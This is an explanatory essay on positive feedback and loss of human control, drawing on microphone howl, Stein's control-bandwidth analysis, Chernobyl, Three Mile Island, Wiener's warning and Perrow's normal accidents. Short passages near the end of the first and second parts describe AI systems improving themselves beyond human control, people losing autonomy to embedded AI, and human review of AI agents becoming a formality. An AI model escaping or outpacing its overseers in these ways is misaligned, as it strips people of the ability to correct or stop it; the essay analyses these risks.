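# Self-reinforcing technological processes that escape human control

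## Feedback and human control: the terms

A self-reinforcing process is one whose output makes it grow further. Engineers call this positive feedback, where "positive" means that a change adds to itself, not that the result is good. Many warnings about technology, from reactor accidents to arms races to AI that designs better AI, rest on the idea that such a process can escape the control of the people who started it. A microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker is a simple example of positive feedback.

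### The howling microphone

The microphone picks up a voice, an amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker plays it into the room. Some of that sound reaches the microphone again, passes through the amplifier again and comes out louder. After enough rounds the room fills with a high-pitched howl. *Advancing Acoustic Howling Suppression through Recursive Training of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the loop as an equation. If the room does nothing except weaken the sound by a constant factor h, the equation reduces to

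y(t) = s(t) + G · h · y(t − Δt)

where y(t) is what the microphone picks up at time t, s(t) is the voice, G is the strength of the amplifier and Δt is the time one trip around the loop takes.

Whether the sound fades or grows depends on the product G · h. At 0.9, each trip around the loop returns nine tenths of the previous sound, so the echo dies away. If the product is 1.1, the sound grows by a tenth on each trip, and the howl continues even after the speaker stops talking. If each trip takes a hundredth of a second, the sound's continuous growth rate is then about 9.5 per second. A process with growth rate p doubles every 0.69/p units of time, so the doubling time here is about 0.07 seconds. After one second the sound would be nearly 14,000 times as strong as when it started. In practice the amplifier reaches its maximum output, which is a limit to growth, long before that, and the howl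 settles at a steady level.

The control delay is the time that people or machines need to notice a process, decide what to do and act. For someone turning down the volume to stop the howl, it may be a second, which is fourteen doublings too late. Slower processes leave more time to act. *An Introduction to Feedback* (Martin, 1997) gives the example of a flask of bacteria that double every half hour. With enough space and food, 100 cells become 25,600 in four hours. A laboratory assistant who needs thirty minutes to react will always face twice the number of cells last counted, but that is still ample time to put the flask in the refrigerator.

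In negative feedback, by contrast, a response pushes the process back toward a set level. When a room cools, the thermostat turns on the furnace, and the room warms again. Martin contrasts this with people who put on sweaters. They also react to the cold, but a sweater does not change the room's temperature, so there is no loop.

Delay can also spoil negative feedback. In an essay on where to intervene in a system, the systems analyst Donella Meadows recalls a London hotel shower that swung between hot and cold because it took at least a minute to respond to the taps. Meadows argues that a delay matters relative to how fast the controlled system is changing. For the same reason, Meadows would usually rather slow the growth than strengthen the response to it, just as a driver going too fast does better to slow down than to ask for more responsive brakes. The next section covers the mathematics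 of how much delay a controller can tolerate.

Meadows also holds that a system with an unchecked positive loop will eventually destroy itself, and that such systems are therefore rare. "Destroy" is too strong a word for the microphone, which only produces a howl. Each example in the essay can end in two ways. An epidemic, for instance, may end because it runs out of people to infect or because people take steps to avoid infection. Only the second is control, so the fact that a process stopped doesn't show that people stopped it.

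### Maruyama's general statement

Magoroh Maruyama (1963) gave the classic general account of the idea in *The Second Cybernetics*. Cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, had concentrated on thermostats and similar systems. Maruyama wanted equal attention for what he called deviation-amplifying mutual causal processes, in which things influence one another so that a small or accidental "initial kick" grows into a large departure from the starting point. For example, water collects in a small crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water. Eventually a tree takes root there and its roots widen the crack further.

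Maruyama's longer example is a city. On a uniform plain, one farmer happens to settle at a particular spot. Others follow, one of them opens a tool shop, a food stand appears beside it, and a village grows. The village makes it easier to sell crops, which brings more farms, which support a larger village. A historian who later looks for something special about the spot will find nothing, and the first farmer doesn't explain the city either. Maruyama concludes that similar conditions can produce very different results, even in a fully deterministic world. Years later, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, he was still arguing against the search for a "prime mover". Such a process is hard to control because once the village is trading, the city will grow even if the first farmer leaves.

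Maruyama also distinguishes the loops by giving each influence a sign, which is plus if the two things change in the same direction and minus if they change in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minuses counteracts change. For example, more people produce more garbage, which leads to more bacteria and disease, and more disease leaves fewer people, so the loop has one minus. A loop with an even number of minuses, including zero, amplifies change. More people bring modernization and better sanitation, which reduces disease, and less disease leaves more people, so this loop has two minuses. Both loops can run in the same city at once, and their relative strength determines which has the greater effect. Amplification also works downward, since a shrinking city may modernize less, attract fewer migrants and shrink further.

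Two things can influence each other without forming a feedback loop. Maruyama imagines an iron company and a tool company that buy from each other. If each has plenty of other suppliers and customers, neither one's output depends on the other's, and if both grow at once, the cause may be a new shipbuilding industry nearby. Similarly, two countries that arm at the same time may be responding to something other than each other. A self-reinforcing loop can also become self-limiting as it grows. Investment builds capital, which makes more investment possible, until taxes that hardly mattered on small profits become large enough to halt the growth.

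The counting rule shows which way a loop pushes, but not whether the push takes seconds or centuries, which is most of what a person trying to intervene needs to know.

### What a self-reinforcing process is not

People often use "runaway" for events that have no feedback loop. A crane dropping its load may kill someone, but the accident is not self-reinforcing.

Large computer services can suffer what engineers call metastable failures, in which a feedback loop keeps the service down after the original trigger has disappeared. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 such failures at 11 organizations. Typically, a brief overload makes some requests fail, the programs that sent them try again, and the repeated requests keep the service overloaded, so repairing the original fault does not help. Such retries sustained more than half of the failures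 studied. However, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), from researchers at a very large cloud provider, reports that automatic defenses prevent or limit the vast majority of failures and that metastable ones are rare.

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one causes the next. A row of dominoes is a simple example. It keeps falling after the first push, but each domino falls once, the pace stays roughly constant, and the process stops at the end of the row. Real cascades are often less simple. When a power line disconnects, its load shifts to the remaining lines, so each loss can make further losses more likely. A blackout may therefore combine a simple cascade with self-reinforcing feedback.

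Technological momentum is the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the resistance to change that large technical systems gain as they grow. This resistance differs from self-reinforcement. Meadows notes that an inefficient car fleet takes ten to twenty years to turn over. That makes the fleet hard to change, but it is not self-reinforcing, because old cars do not produce more old cars.

Finally, some harmful processes continue because somebody wants them to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates accidents from misuse and gives the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as a precedent for misuse. Stopping such attacks requires stopping the sender. Feedback can also be intentional. Since the 1960s, rock guitarists have deliberately made their amplifiers howl with feedback, which they stop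 by turning the volume down.

### Whose control?

"Beyond human control" is incomplete unless the writer says whose control is meant. Operator control means that the people running a process can stop it. Institutional control means that one company or one government can stop it. Collective control means that rivals can stop it only by acting together.

In the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, operators lost control of the grid, while the companies and governments above them kept it or soon regained it. The blackout began a few minutes after 4 p.m. and affected an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Automatic relays disconnected lines far faster than anyone in a control room could follow, and by 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down (Beauregard-Tellier and Myers,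 2004). Power came back, although parts of the United States waited two days and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The day after the failure, the U.S. and Canadian governments ordered an inquiry, which later recommended mandatory reliability standards with government oversight, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

Fishing can have the opposite problem, in which operators and institutions fully control their own boats but nobody controls the fishery. Meadows points out that scarcer fish fetch higher prices, which makes it more profitable to catch those that remain. Any captain can turn the boat around, and any company can sell its fleet, but neither step saves the fish if competitors keep fishing.

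### What "unstoppable" can mean

Someone who calls a process unstoppable may mean that nobody could have stopped it, that stopping it would have required sacrifices nobody would accept, or that nobody tried. In the 2003 blackout, the third situation quickly became the first. Once the cascade was under way, nobody could have stopped it by hand. Shortly before that, cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Ohio might have prevented it, if Beauregard-Tellier and Myers are right. That figure, which like nearly all such figures was reconstructed after the event, is about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually affected. The operators did not make the cut because they did not realize in time that their system was in danger, so "nobody tried" can describe ignorance as well as choice.

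Price is the hardest of these terms to pin down. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests per second. With a cache, a store of ready answers that handles 90 percent of requests, the service can accept up to 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, the whole load falls on the database. The operator could remove the danger by never accepting more than 300 requests per second, but operators choose the risk because the safe limit would mean turning away nine customers in ten, every day, to prevent a rare failure. Yet once a metastable failure has begun, turning customers away is a common cure, and engineers did it directly in over 55 percent of the cases. They accepted a loss during an outage that they had refused in advance, and one outage lasted more than three days.

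Even stopping microphone feedback involves a trade-off. *Acoustic Echo Control Based on Sound Object Identification for Suppressing Howling* (Hoshuyama, 2026) addresses meeting rooms where several conference devices pick up one another's sound along paths that ordinary echo cancellers do not cover. It proposes keeping every channel muted unless the sound is new. In a simulation, this suppressed the howling but somewhat reduced speech quality, which most people would accept. When people refuse to make the sacrifice needed to stop a process, they show what they value, and others in charge might have chosen differently. A process fully escapes human control only when the people with the power to act lack the time or means to stop it.

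### Where people have made the claim

The claim comes up at very different scales. In industrial plants and power grids, the worry is that failures combine faster than operators can understand them. Computer programs that react to one another raise a similar worry. Chin cites the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. In arms races and crises, each side's precautions alarm the other, and collective control is missing. Some wars have grown far beyond the governments' original aims. Some writers extend the claim to technology as a whole, arguing that competition rewards whoever adopts a new technique, regardless of what anyone wants.

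The newest candidate is AI research, where AI systems may speed up the work that produces better AI systems. Chin distinguishes a sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, possibly by improving itself, from a gradual one, in which many AI systems become so embedded in society that people lose their autonomy. Chin calls the sudden version "linear" and assigns feedback loops to the gradual one. "Linear" may describe what a superintelligent AI does once it exists, but self-improvement is a feedback loop in the same sense as the howl.

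## How fast a process can grow before it cannot be controlled

When a stick balanced on the palm of a hand starts to lean, gravity pulls it further over, so the lean feeds its own growth. Most people can correct a broomstick's lean in time, but a pencil falls too fast for almost anyone. The control engineer Gunter Stein used stick balancing to explain a limit on all feedback control in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture to fellow engineers. He worried that automatic controls were running more and more dangerous machines that people could not steer by hand, while control theorists were losing interest in the physical consequences.

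### Growth rate against bandwidth

The printed version, Stein (2003), gives the growth rate of the lean as p = √(g/L) for a stick with all its weight at the top, where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the length of the stick. For a 10-foot stick, p is about 1.8 per second, so a small lean doubles every 0.39 seconds. For a 1-foot stick, p is about 5.7 per second, and the lean doubles every 0.12 seconds.

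The comparison uses the controller's available bandwidth, Ω, which is the range of frequencies over which it responds reliably. Stein estimates that a person can make at most about two back-and-forth corrections per second, or 10 to 15 radians per second. The calculations below use 12 radians per second. Bandwidth is closely related to control delay, because a controller that reacts late cannot keep up with quick changes. *Width, Memory, and Delay* (2026), which applies the same theory to groups of cooperating agents, also treats delay as a limit on the frequencies at which a controller can suppress disturbances.

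Engineers judge a feedback loop by its sensitivity, S, which compares the effect of a disturbance with and without the controller. At a given frequency, an S of 0.5 means that the controller halves the disturbance, and an S of 2 means that it doubles it. Hendrik Bode, for whom the lecture series is named, found that the logarithm of S, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total that no controller can change. For a process with a single self-reinforcing motion of growth rate p,

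∫ ln S(ω) dω = πp

where ω is frequency and runs from zero to infinity. For a process that is stable on its own, the total is zero. A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must therefore amplify them at others. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. A self-reinforcing process starts with a pile of dirt already on the site, and the pile grows with p.

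On paper the designer could spread the dirt over an infinite range of frequencies in a layer too thin to matter. In practice nobody knows precisely how the equipment behaves above Ω, so nearly all of the dirt has to fit between zero and Ω. The lowest possible pile is a level one, with the same S at every frequency in that range. The integral then becomes Ω · ln S = πp, which gives

S = exp(πp/Ω)

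No controller can keep its worst sensitivity below this value. When Ω is 12, the minimum is 1.6 for the 10-foot stick, 4.4 for the 1-foot stick and about 8 for a 6-inch pencil. The reciprocal of S measures how far the loop is from instability. That margin is about 0.6 for the long stick and 0.2 for the short one, so a small mistake that would leave the long stick standing makes the short one fall.

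In the formula, difficulty rises exponentially with the ratio of p to Ω, with no speed at which control suddenly becomes impossible. A process that a slow controller cannot handle may therefore be easy for a fast one. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that Ω should be at least ten times p, which would keep S down to about 1.4. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, fell short of this. Its nose-up or nose-down motion grew at up to 6 per second, like the lean of a 1-foot stick, and its bending fuselage and its computers limited Ω to about 40. Because the aircraft also had to resist slower disturbances well, the best S it could reach was about 1.75. Several design teams using the most advanced methods of the day failed to meet the military's stability margins, and the X-29 flew only under a special exemption. It completed 374 flights without an accident. The rule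 of ten leaves a comfortable margin, and control is still possible somewhat beyond it. Applied to balancing a stick by hand, the rule would require a stick at least about 22 feet long, but people can balance shorter ones.

### Too slow, too weak or switched off

A controller can also be fast enough and still too weak. Saturation is the point at which it is already pushing as hard or as fast as it can. Stein's argument is easiest to see with a single quantity x that grows at rate p, while the controller can reduce it by at most U per second:

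dx/dt = px − u, with u no greater than U

Once x exceeds U/p, the process adds more each second than the controller can remove, so x keeps growing even at full control effort. A control delay of d seconds lowers the limit on the initial disturbance to (U/p) · exp(−pd), because x grows by a factor of exp(pd) before the controller acts. At a growth rate of 2 per second, a one-second delay reduces the largest recoverable disturbance to about a seventh of its value without delay. A system that has handled small disturbances for years may therefore fail completely at a slightly larger one.

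A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989 because of saturation. Its wing and tail surfaces could not move as fast as the computer commanded, and its controls went into growing oscillations. The Gripen was only about half as unstable as the X-29. Saab redesigned the control program, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993, and Saab had to redesign the program again to fix the problem.

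The remaining danger is that the controller stops working or that someone switches it off. A stable aircraft can cruise for a while without its computers, but in an unstable one, as Stein puts it, "you eject or you die". Even very good electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so designers install several copies and let the majority overrule a faulty one. The X-29 had three digital channels and three simpler analog ones in reserve. The backups were different partly because identical copies would share any design error. Engineers deliberately make aircraft unstable, and therefore dependent on their controllers, because a less stable aircraft needs less tail, carries more and maneuvers better.

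### How delayed neutrons slow a reactor

The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor would grow far too fast for people to control if every neutron appeared as soon as a nucleus split. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that split other nuclei. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. If the factor is 1, the power is steady, and if it is 1.001, each generation is 0.1% larger than the last.

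The speed of that growth depends on how long a generation takes. An example in *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a U.S. Department of Energy handbook, uses a generation time of 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons, which are released at the moment of splitting. With prompt neutrons alone, a factor of 1.001 would make the power grow exponentially at a rate of 0.001/0.00005, or 20 per second. The power would double every 0.035 seconds and multiply by nearly 500 million in one second.

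However, 0.65 percent of the neutrons in the example come later, from fragments of split nuclei that take time to decay. Their generation time averages 12.5 seconds, which raises the average for all neutrons to 0.0813 seconds, because 0.0065 × 12.5 is about 0.081. The same factor of 1.001 now gives a growth rate of about 0.012 per second. BYU's *Lecture 19 notes*, from a course on reactors, give nearly the same result, with power rising by only 1.2 percent in a second. At that rate, the power doubles in a little under a minute.

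If a person with a bandwidth of 12 had to control this growth by hand, the smallest achievable S would be about 190 with prompt neutrons alone and 1.003 with delayed neutrons included. S falls because the delayed neutrons make the process about 1,600 times slower, while the operator's speed stays the same. This illustrates Meadows's advice to slow the growth before trying to strengthen the response.

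Delayed neutrons give this protection only while the multiplication factor exceeds 1 by less than their share of all neutrons, 0.0065 in the example. Above that, prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing by themselves, and their short generation time determines how fast it grows. Reactor designers therefore need to make sure that no ordinary disturbance can push the factor that high, which the designers of the Chernobyl reactor failed to do.

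### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. Stein's lecture used the accident as its main example of engineers and operators who had not respected an unstable process, and relied on a summary of what Soviet experts had presented in 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group also known as INSAG-7, revised that account after new Soviet investigations. It describes the same basic feedback but gives a different explanation of who failed and how.

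Steam drove the feedback loop. Water flowed through about 1,600 tubes in a large block of graphite, where the heat of the fuel boiled it. The graphite was the reactor's moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei, while the water absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, and the graphite kept moderating. The power rose, which made more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (a void is a steam bubble). A reactor that loses its moderator slows down, so the reaction can't have strengthened because water is a better moderator than steam, as Stein suggests. At normal power, other effects outweighed the effect of the steam. According to calculations after the accident, losing all of the cooling water could add reactivity equal to four to five times the share of delayed neutrons, far more than enough for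 prompt neutrons to sustain the reaction alone.

The staff planned to test whether a turbine spinning down could still supply electricity to the plant. They meant to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, out of a normal 3,200. Shortly after midnight, as they switched between control systems, the power fell to 30 megawatts. Stein attributes the fall to an operator who forgot a setting, but the IAEA reports that the cause is unknown and that there may have been no such error. The reactor was also filling with xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons. To get back to even 200 megawatts, the operators had to pull out nearly all of the control rods, which limit the reaction by absorbing neutrons. They then went ahead with the test at that power.

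Stein estimates that only six to eight rods remained in the core. The operators probably didn't know this. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 meters from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes each time and had become unreliable that night. Plant staff knew the minimum was 15 but thought its purpose was to keep the power even across the core. They did not know that removing rods also strengthened the steam feedback. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that nothing in the reactor's documentation warned them that the shutdown system could increase the reactor's power if too few rods were in the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in saying so, but INSAG-7 largely supports the point.

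The test began at 1:23:04. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was powering slowed too. Less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and the power began to rise. The automatic controller drove its rods in at full speed, and at 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, which sent in the rest. Stein estimates from the recorded power curve that the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, about the rate at which a 10-foot stick tips over. A person can balance such a stick, but these rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, long enough for the power to double 40 to 50 times at Stein's rate. Rods that were already partly inserted would have begun to absorb neutrons as soon as they moved, but most were starting from the top. Stein cites an estimate that the power peaked at 300,000 megawatts, about 100 times the reactor's rated power. The last burst may have been faster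 than Stein's growth rate, which comes from one stretch of the curve.

Besides being slow, the rods at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core during the emergency shutdown. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully out, there was more than a meter of water beneath the graphite. The reaction increased because the graphite pushed this water aside as the rod came down. INSAG-7 describes this effect as probably decisive, but leaves open what started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the plant's log, which records severe shocks and rods that stopped before reaching the bottom. Stein's lecture describes the controller as too slow and too weak, but does not mention that it also increased the reaction.

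The revision also weakens Stein's claim that the operators twice disabled automatic shutdowns that would have saved the plant. The rules required them to block the turbine-triggered shutdown at such low power. If they had left it on, it would have sent the same faulty rods into the core when the test began and might have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner. They had also blocked the emergency cooling for some 11 hours, with permission for the test, but according to INSAG-7 this probably did not affect the explosion. They had, however, effectively disabled the shutdown system by pulling the rods so far out that none could reduce the reaction quickly.

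Nobody could have stopped the surge in the last seconds, but people had several chances to prevent it earlier. The operators could have abandoned the test when the power fell, and INSAG-7 still judges some of their decisions harshly, especially changing the test plan on the spot. The designers had much longer, because staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rods' reverse effect in 1983, three years before the explosion. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but the changes were not made. After the explosion, Soviet engineers reduced the steam feedback in the remaining reactors of this type, made their shutdown systems faster and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

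### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, argued that people could lose control of machines simply by being slow. He rejected the common reassurance that people can always step in and change what machines do because they build them and nothing comes out that people didn't put in.

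Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but the machine can finish its task long before they do, when their criticism is no longer useful. The power to stop it is not enough either, because human action is a form of feedback and depends on information. Wiener compares this with ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because the body's signals about its position do not arrive. Someone with an off switch may likewise learn too late that they need to use it. The operators at Chernobyl were in a similar position because they had no current count of their rods. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

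The essay's examples involve different causes of delay. A driver may hit a wall before reaching the brake because reacting takes time. A factory told to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt an owner who learns six months too late that production should have stopped. Making bottles is not a fast process, and the owner could have shut the factory on any day of those six months, but didn't know to do so because no one had checked the sales.

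Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, the machine puts out nothing that someone has not put in.

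This is a good answer to the fear that machines will develop desires of their own, a fear Wiener invited by comparing machines to slaves who might come to dominate their masters. It does not answer his argument about time, which requires only a fast process, a late correction and an instruction that turns out to be wrong. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked, but the owner still goes bankrupt.

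Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) called the later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified, and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Two decades of useful computers were some evidence for his view. Samuel also wrote that computers are a million times as fast as the brain, which is the premise of Wiener's argument, but he treated this only as a reason to expect computers to be useful.

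### From machines to societies

Wiener's bottle factory suggests that Stein's comparison also applies to companies and governments. If a process doubles every six months and a government needs two years to respond, the process will be 16 times as large when the response begins. If it doubles every twenty years, it will grow by only 7 percent in that time. This calculation requires only a constant growth rate during the delay. The condition for saturation also applies, because a response that removes less than the process adds will fail however early it begins.

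*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the comparison to financial firms that use AI agents. One of its conditions for safe operation is that the average time to detect a problem, plus the time to react, is shorter than the time the problem takes to escalate. Detection time is proportional to the interval between checks, so a firm that checks twice as often detects problems in half the time. More frequent checks don't shorten the reaction time, which is why exchanges have automatic trading halts. They also help only if someone can act on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way of changing the outcome, without which approval is largely a formality.

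Bode's theorem itself does not apply to governments. It concerns a linear system, in which twice the push has twice the effect, with one controller whose behavior stays the same. Stein admits that people do not behave this way even when balancing a stick. Nobody has measured the bandwidth of a parliament, so putting a guess into exp(πp/Ω) would give a precise but meaningless number. A government can pass a law before trouble starts and change the rules while a process is under way. Its members may also disagree about whether they want the process to stop, which Stein's formula leaves out.

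An institution can also partly choose how quickly it responds. A pilot cannot choose faster reflexes, but a government can shorten its response time by hiring inspectors, agreeing in advance on who may order a halt, and practicing. When a government responds too late to a process that doubles every few years, the first thing to check is whether it prepared.

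## Normal accidents: why some systems may be bound to fail

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will sooner or later fail in ways that people cannot prepare for, because small faults will combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no operator understands in time. He concluded that society should give up the most dangerous of these technologies, including nuclear power.

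### Perrow's argument

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that followed the book, restates the theory. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail at times.
2. Some systems have high interactive complexity, which means that their parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. In such a system, two or more small failures can combine into something nobody foresaw.
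3. If the system is also tightly coupled, with little slack between its parts, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening.
4. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail and interact with the rest.
5. A complex, tightly coupled system will therefore have such an accident eventually, however hard people try to prevent it.
6. If the accident could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, society should abandon the system, cut it back sharply or redesign it completely.

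Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. "Normal" means that the possibility is inherent in the system. Such accidents may still be very rare, since several things have to go wrong together. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow expected about sixteen further serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors in five years, or about one for every 25 of the roughly 400 reactor-years of operation in that period. No American power reactor melted down in the following four decades, but the forecast is hard to score because "near accident" is a loose term.

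Calling accidents "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any system whose chance of failure stays above zero will fail if it runs for long enough. If each of 400 plants has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there will be about one accident every 25 years on average. The same arithmetic applies to fairly simple systems such as dams. Perrow's distinctive claim is that effort cannot reduce the chance of failure far enough in complex systems, because the usual remedies add complexity. Much of his argument therefore depends on what he says about safety devices.

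Perrow placed technologies on a chart with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. Some of his examples are:

| | Mostly linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, post offices, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

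In a linear system such as an assembly line, a failure affects the next step in a visible sequence, so a stoppage in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, so a fault in one part can show up unexpectedly in the other. Universities are full of unexpected interactions too, but they have slack. If a teacher is absent, someone else can take the class, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision.

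A technology can also move across the chart. Perrow says that most systems become more linear over time, and gives the example of the jet engine, which is simpler than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once it could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes. Systems that remain both complex and tightly coupled also face an organizational problem. Tight coupling requires quick orders from the top, where people can see the whole system, but complexity requires freedom for the operators below, who can notice odd combinations of small faults. Perrow doubts that an organization can provide both.

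### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Early that morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel went on producing heat, as it does after any shutdown. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed. With too little water to carry the heat away, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened. It should have closed again soon, but it stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

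The reactor was now losing its cooling water through the open valve, and high-pressure pumps came on to replace it. Perrow explains that the operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, where the pressure was rising while the pressure in the core was falling. They had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling up completely, so they turned down the pumps, reducing the flow of water that the core needed. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived realized what was wrong. By the end, more than half of the core had melted.

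Perrow counts four failures in the Three Mile Island accident, any one of which the operators could have handled easily. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. People were slow to understand the accident even afterward. Perrow's 1981 article describes the core as damaged but not melted. *Book Review* (1985), a law journal's review of *Normal Accidents*, mentions that the government had recently disclosed, almost six years after the accident, that some of the fuel had melted.

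Most of the Three Mile Island accident was not self-reinforcing. The chain reaction had stopped, and the heat left in the fuel was slowly declining. The core melted because a valve leaked for two hours while people misread their instruments. A feedback loop began only once the fuel was very hot, when its zirconium casing reacted with steam. That reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the temperature rises. But a system accident does not require a feedback loop, only failures that combine and operators who do not understand them. The operators at Three Mile Island lost control because they were confused, and they would have had time to act if they had known what to do.

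### Had anyone foreseen it?

Perrow's own article gives good evidence that someone could have prevented the accident, although he calls it unpreventable. On September 24, 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also turned down the high-pressure pumps. Luckily, the plant was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before it damaged the core. Kelley, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo recommending a warning to every plant with this equipment.

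The memo moved slowly through the company. It reached the customer service division, whose manager, Karrasch, said he had passed it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. When a colleague eventually asked him about it at the water cooler, Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and left for a meeting. The colleague was unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning after the Three Mile Island accident, nineteen months after Kelley wrote it. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority named Michelson had described the same sequence from theory alone, including the misleading pressurizer reading and the operators' mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received his report in November 1977 but did not share it.

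Perrow replies that nobody can heed every warning. Plants sent the commission about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and the commission had no reasonable system for analyzing them. Karrasch insisted that communication had not failed and that the memo had been a low priority. Perrow thinks he was right, since the memo's importance was clear only in hindsight.

This reply changes the argument. At least two engineers had anticipated the interaction, so people were capable of understanding it. The operators on duty could not, because they did not have the engineers' analysis, and the institutions above them overlooked it. Reading 2,000 reports a year is a large job, but an agency can hire people to do it. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, makes a similar objection, contrasting Perrow's technological explanation with one that traces major accidents to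 failures of management. If the best-known example of a normal accident has an ordinary managerial explanation, the theory loses much of its support.

Perrow makes a good point, though, that investigators usually blame the people at the lowest level first, because then the system needs only better operators, not a redesign. The 1985 review quotes the President's Commission on the accident, which named "inappropriate operator action" as the major cause, although the operators had done what their training told them to do.

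### How many accidents fit?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins had already criticized the theory more broadly in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its terms are too vague to identify which accidents belong in it, that it is wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use to policymakers.

Perrow accepts much of the point about numbers. He does not count the *Challenger* space shuttle, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Chernobyl or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He says such component failures are far more common than system accidents everywhere. He also asks why there has been only one Bhopal when hundreds of chemical plants could have had one. After that disaster, the U.S. government counted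 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential at American plants in 20 years. None became a catastrophe, because the wind, the hour or the distance to the nearest homes happened to be favorable. Luck therefore explains part of the good record at other plants.

The vagueness is harder to excuse. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a note in which Perrow admits that he may have placed systems on his chart partly by how often they had accidents. If air traffic control had few accidents, he might have assumed it was not very complex or tightly coupled and then looked for evidence of that. A chart made this way cannot confirm that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents.

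Leveson and colleagues, mostly engineers, also compare the chart with the safety records of different industries. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mines, refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents, although mining and manufacturing are lower on the chart. The comparison is partly unfair, because Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately from other manufacturing, in the dangerous corner. He also doesn't claim that systems in that corner have the most accidents of every kind, and he attributes most mining accidents to preventable single failures. A proper test would count only system accidents, per hour of operation, in systems whose complexity was measured beforehand.

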